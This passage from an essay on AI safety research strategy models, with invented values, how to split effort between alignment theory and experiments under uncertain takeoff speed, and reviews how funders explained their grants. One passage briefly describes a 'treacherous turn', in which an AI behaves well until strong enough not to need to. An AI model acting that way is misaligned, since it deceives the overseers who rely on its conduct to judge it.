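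An agreement of this length would help the 12-year theoretical project only a little. If takeoff is early and fast, a pause of 18.9 months leaves about 3.8 years in total, less than the four years of work that nobody can speed up. With a pause of 25.5 months, theorists could finish if they did the rest of the work about 21 times as fast as today. With Plan A's five-year pause, they would need to do it only about two and a half times as fast, but Gan's main example would have to change a great deal for the two countries to keep a pause that long.

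## How to divide research effort when takeoff speed is uncertain

Researchers and funders have to choose between theory and experiments before they know how fast takeoff will be. The table gives invented values for one more year of each kind of work. As before, a fast takeoff lasts about fifteen months and a slow one about ten years.

| One more year of | Value in a fast takeoff | Value in a slow takeoff |
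|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3 | 1 |
| Experiments | 1 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected values are

$$V_{\text{theory}}=3p+(1-p)=1+2p,\qquad V_{\text{experiments}}=p+4(1-p)=4-3p$$

Theory is better than experiments only if *p*, the probability of a fast takeoff, is above 60%. At 50%, a year of theory is worth 2 and a year of experiments is worth 2.5. The threshold is above 50% because a wrong choice reduces the value of the research by 3 in a slow takeoff and by only 2 in a fast one.

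The value of 3 assumes that theorists have a good chance of finishing in time. If takeoff is early as well as fast, they probably don't, so suppose theory is worth only 0.5 in a fast takeoff. Experiments are then better however likely a fast takeoff is, because even in a fast takeoff a year of experiments is worth 1 and a year of theory 0.5. Takeoff speed would no longer affect this choice, though it would still affect how dangerous the future is.

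### When takeoff speed is a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Takeoff speed is a crux for this choice only if one kind of work is better in a fast takeoff and the other in a slow one. Even then, two people who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and 50% should make the same choice if the better option changes only when that chance is above 60%.

Their bigger disagreement might be about whether theorists can finish. Suppose theory is worth 3 in a fast takeoff if it is finished and nothing if it isn't. With an even chance of finishing, the probability of a fast takeoff needed to favor theory rises from 60% to about 86%. With a one-in-three chance, theory is worth no more than experiments even in a fast takeoff, so takeoff speed no longer affects the choice.

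Takeoff speed can also stop mattering to the choice if theory is valuable enough in a slow takeoff. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues, without great confidence, that people who imagine a slow takeoff in which defences keep up with new dangers still need to solve some of the hard alignment problems deeply. If that requires theory, a year of theory might be worth 5 in a slow takeoff instead of 1, and theory would then be the better choice however likely a slow takeoff is.

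### Why a mixture is usually better

The first table treats every year of work as equally valuable, so the best choice is always to put everything into one kind. In practice, the first few theorists probably work on the most promising questions, and later ones add less. Suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times as much work is only twice as valuable. If a share *x* of all effort goes to theory, the total value is

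$$V=(1+2p)\sqrt{x}+(4-3p)\sqrt{1-x}$$

and the best share is

$$x^*=\frac{(1+2p)^2}{(1+2p)^2+(4-3p)^2}$$

The next table shows this share, along with the share if theory is worth only 0.5 in a fast takeoff.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Best share for theory if worth 3 | Best share for theory if worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 39% | 8% |
| 80% | 73% | 12% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% |

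Some theory is now worthwhile in every case. Misjudging takeoff speed also loses less value. In both columns, an even split between theory and experiments achieves at least 86% of the best possible value, whatever the probability of a fast takeoff. If theory is worth 3 and a fast takeoff has an 80% chance, putting everything into experiments achieves only about half of the best possible value. The exact percentages depend on the square root, which is a guess, but people who are very unsure about takeoff speed have good reason to avoid either extreme.

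Researchers also differ in what they are good at. Using the first table's figures, someone who could do either a year's worth of experiments or a year and a half's worth of theory in the same time should choose theory if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 42%. Someone who is twice as productive at experiments as at theory should choose theory only if the chance is above 87.5%. If it is between those figures, the first person should do theory and the second should do experiments, and neither needs a more precise forecast.

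The best choice for an individual also depends on what other people are doing. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, so that the best share for theory is 39%, but only 10% of the field's effort goes to it. One more year of theory is then worth 2.4 times as much as one more year of experiments, so an individual should do theory even though the field as a whole should mostly do experiments. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research plausibly won't happen unless people concerned about safety do it, while much empirical work would happen anyway. This fits Shlegeris's view that companies will fix the problems they meet in their own products.

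Nora reasoned similarly about PIBBSS in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*. She favoured giving roughly 10–15% of fellowship places to people doing experimental machine learning, partly because that would improve the group as a whole. Above 20%, she would worry that the programme would lose what made it distinctive, since MATS, another training programme, already served such researchers. That share is sensible for one organization, but it is weak evidence for the right share across the whole field.

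Theory and experiments can also make each other more valuable. Clem, who led the fellowship that year, thought that fundamental work on agency and learning would benefit enormously from close contact with experiments and was very likely to inform work on near-future systems. Clem expected such work to be valuable in many scenarios, including ones without an intelligence explosion. If so, a theorist who works with experimenters is more valuable than either table suggests, at any takeoff speed.

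### Learning the speed early

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance and has to choose between the options in the first table. Without more information they should do experiments, which have an expected value of 2.5. If they could learn the speed first, they would get 3 in a fast takeoff and 4 in a slow one, for an average of 3.5, a gain of 1. Someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance would gain 0.2, from 3.7 to 3.9. If theory were worth 0.5 in a fast takeoff, learning the speed wouldn't help either person, because they would do experiments whatever they learned.

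Real evidence about takeoff is less reliable than this. If a sign points to the correct speed 80% of the time, the first person's expected value rises to 3.0. A sign that is right only 60% of the time is worthless to them, because even a sign of a fast takeoff would only raise their probability of one to the threshold, where the two options are equally good.

The evidence also has to arrive while people can still act on it. The most direct sign of a fast takeoff would be a series of doublings, each taking less time than the last. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.5, anyone who waited to see three doublings would have about four months left. Someone who acted after two would have six and a half months, but would be relying on a single comparison of doubling times.

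So it matters which work people start with. Suppose theory that begins only after the speed becomes clear is worth 1 in a fast takeoff, because so little time is left, and experiments that begin at that point are worth 3 in a slow takeoff, instead of the usual 4. People who start with theory and switch if takeoff turns out to be slow get 3 either way. People who start with experiments and switch if it turns out to be fast get 1 in a fast takeoff and 4 in a slow one, which averages 2.5 if both speeds are equally likely. Starting with theory is now better if the chance of a fast takeoff is above a third, rather than above 60%.

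This argument for theory is stronger than the simple comparison, because only a slow takeoff leaves time to correct a mistake. But it fails if even theorists who start today can't finish before a fast takeoff. It also depends on theorists quickly becoming good experimenters, which many could not do.

Watching for the causes of a fast takeoff would be more useful than waiting for the acceleration itself. AI companies could report how well small experiments predict what works in large models, and whether training a leading model still takes months. METR could repeat its estimate for Anthropic after a few months to see whether the pace was still rising. None of these signs would give much warning of the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

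Another sign is which research AI speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. The main reasons it gives are that capabilities research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast comes from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model, but the reasoning fits two other results: Chen and colleagues' agents did well with benchmarks, and Kirgis and colleagues' did badly without them. If the forecast looks right early on, people should put less weight on plans in which AI does alignment research during takeoff. They could also try to change the outcome, as the author suggests, by building tools and benchmarks for safety research now, or by getting companies to give safety researchers better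 access to their AI.

Visible failures are a weaker sign. Issa Rice's wiki's *Importance of knowing about AI takeoff* notes that in some scenarios people should expect early misalignment as a warning, and in others a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. Which scenario occurs affects how much people must understand in theory before they can learn from experience. The attack on Hugging Face was an early warning of some kind, but it doesn't show that the rest of takeoff will be slow or that later failures will be equally visible.

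### Working on the worlds where research can succeed

Some people plan for the scenario in which their work would do the most good, rather than weighing every scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, used this reasoning to recommend preparing for fast takeoffs. They thought a slow takeoff would give researchers a better idea of the systems they were preparing for and bring much wider public support, perhaps leading to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Work done today would therefore be a tiny part of all safety work in a slow takeoff, but a large part in a fast one.

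Their argument is strong if the numbers are roughly right. Suppose the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, and a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work. Extra work is then 100 times as valuable in a fast takeoff, so preparing for one is the better choice if it has more than about a 1% chance of happening. But if aligning AI in a fast takeoff takes far more work than anyone can do in time, a little extra achieves nothing. The argument also favours preparing for fast takeoffs in general, which could mean either experiments or theory.

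People can use the same style of reasoning to justify focusing on slow takeoffs. If everyone will die in a fast takeoff whatever researchers do, they may as well work on methods that help in a slow one. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one participant objected strongly to this after James wrote that the easier alignment methods depend on a slow takeoff. The participant said that anyone who justifies research this way has a moral obligation to state, whenever they can spare two sentences, that they are doing the work because it seems tractable and that "the causal reason is not that this work matters".

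The participant was alluding to Yudkowsky's warning about people who act as if their clever plan to save the world will work, reasoning that everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. They risk gradually ceasing to think about the world they actually live in.

James agreed that people should state the premises of their research, and said it would have saved him a lot of confusion if more of them did. But he found the wording of the proposed disclaimer unfair to people who expect a slow takeoff, and said he was very uncertain about the speed himself. Another participant doubted that anyone would add the disclaimer, because people who are honestly uncertain aren't deceiving themselves, and people who believe their work matters wouldn't say that it doesn't.

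Preferring tractable work is reasonable, since research that can't succeed has no value, but the choice should also account for the probability that the conditions each plan needs will hold. Suppose one plan is worth 4 in a slow takeoff and nothing in a fast one, and another is worth 3 in either. If slow and fast takeoffs are equally likely, the first plan has an expected value of 2 and the second 3, but someone who considers only slow takeoffs will choose the first. This error grows with each convenient assumption. If a plan needs a slow takeoff, visible failures and cooperation between companies, and each is independent with even odds, the chance of getting all three is one in eight.

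The request for a disclaimer is therefore reasonable if people drop the accusation. A researcher can write "this plan assumes that takeoff lasts several years" without conceding that the plan is unimportant, and readers can then judge how likely that assumption is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes a similar approach to the plan to use weaker AIs to align stronger ones. It predicts that the plan will work in many worlds but not all, says that the plan depends on unclear assumptions about how slow and coordinated the critical period will be, and concludes that this shouldn't be the only plan.

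Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it might be reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when choosing technical research, but a mistake when choosing a broader strategy, because people's decisions may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. For example, drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it. They also suggested that brain-like AI might be less able to improve itself because it would be opaque, making a slow takeoff more likely. Byrnes expects the opposite, and this disagreement shows how hard it is to influence takeoff speed in the intended direction.

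Which scenario to prepare for can also depend on who is preparing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, is about when AI research becomes fully automated rather than how fast takeoff is, but it says later takeoffs will probably be slower. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when automation comes by 2035 than when it comes by 2027. If the two scenarios were equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier one to deserve priority.

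Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to prepare usefully for a fast takeoff. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. A slower takeoff might let them pay for large numbers of AIs to do research, without recruiting or training anyone. So a researcher and a funder with the same forecast could sensibly prepare for different takeoff speeds.

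The researcher should not necessarily do theory. In the note, detailed plans for using existing techniques look most valuable if automation comes soon. That scenario is close to an early, fast takeoff, in which theorists would have too little time anyway.

### How funders have explained their choices

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research around the world. The institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications in the first round and funded 60 projects. The total available has grown from over £15 million to £27 million. This is a lot for the field. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects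 in 2024.

The projects include theory and experiments. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI, and two Stanford researchers are testing a more predictable way of training it. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The training minimizes the checker's agency. If LawZero succeeds and others adopt its design, developers could deliberately keep very capable AI far from the ideal-agent limit.

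The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute covers this range mainly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and because progress requires many disciplines. It warns readers not to judge a topic's importance by how much detail it gets, and it sets no target share for theory.

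OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it justifies funding outsiders partly by comparative advantage. It says its own researchers are well placed to do work that needs leading models and a lot of compute, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, partly in case today's main methods don't scale as expected.

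Neither organization mentioned takeoff speed when announcing these grants. OpenAI came closest by saying that AI "may advance very quickly". Transformer reported that when the project launched, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said alignment progress was too slow relative to AI's rapid pace, but he was describing the current pace, not how it will change. The omission is more surprising for OpenAI, because *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the company's whole strategy assumes a slow, continuous takeoff is safest. OpenAI also defends releasing AI gradually on the grounds that this reveals problems early, which works better if there is time to fix them between releases.

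Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ranked its topics more openly. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, describes 21 research areas, from adversarial testing to theoretical approaches, and marks the funder's favourites with a star and the areas that face a higher bar with a dagger. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the funder's technical team, says the work includes assessing possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Takeoff speed could affect all three. In a fast takeoff, for example, a theory project might be more important but less likely to finish.

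Theorists also need to know whether funding will last. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first grants in February 2026, it planned to open another round that summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An interruption harms a twelve-year project more than a six-month experiment, so a funder that wants theory as insurance against a fast takeoff has to keep paying for it while takeoff still looks slow.
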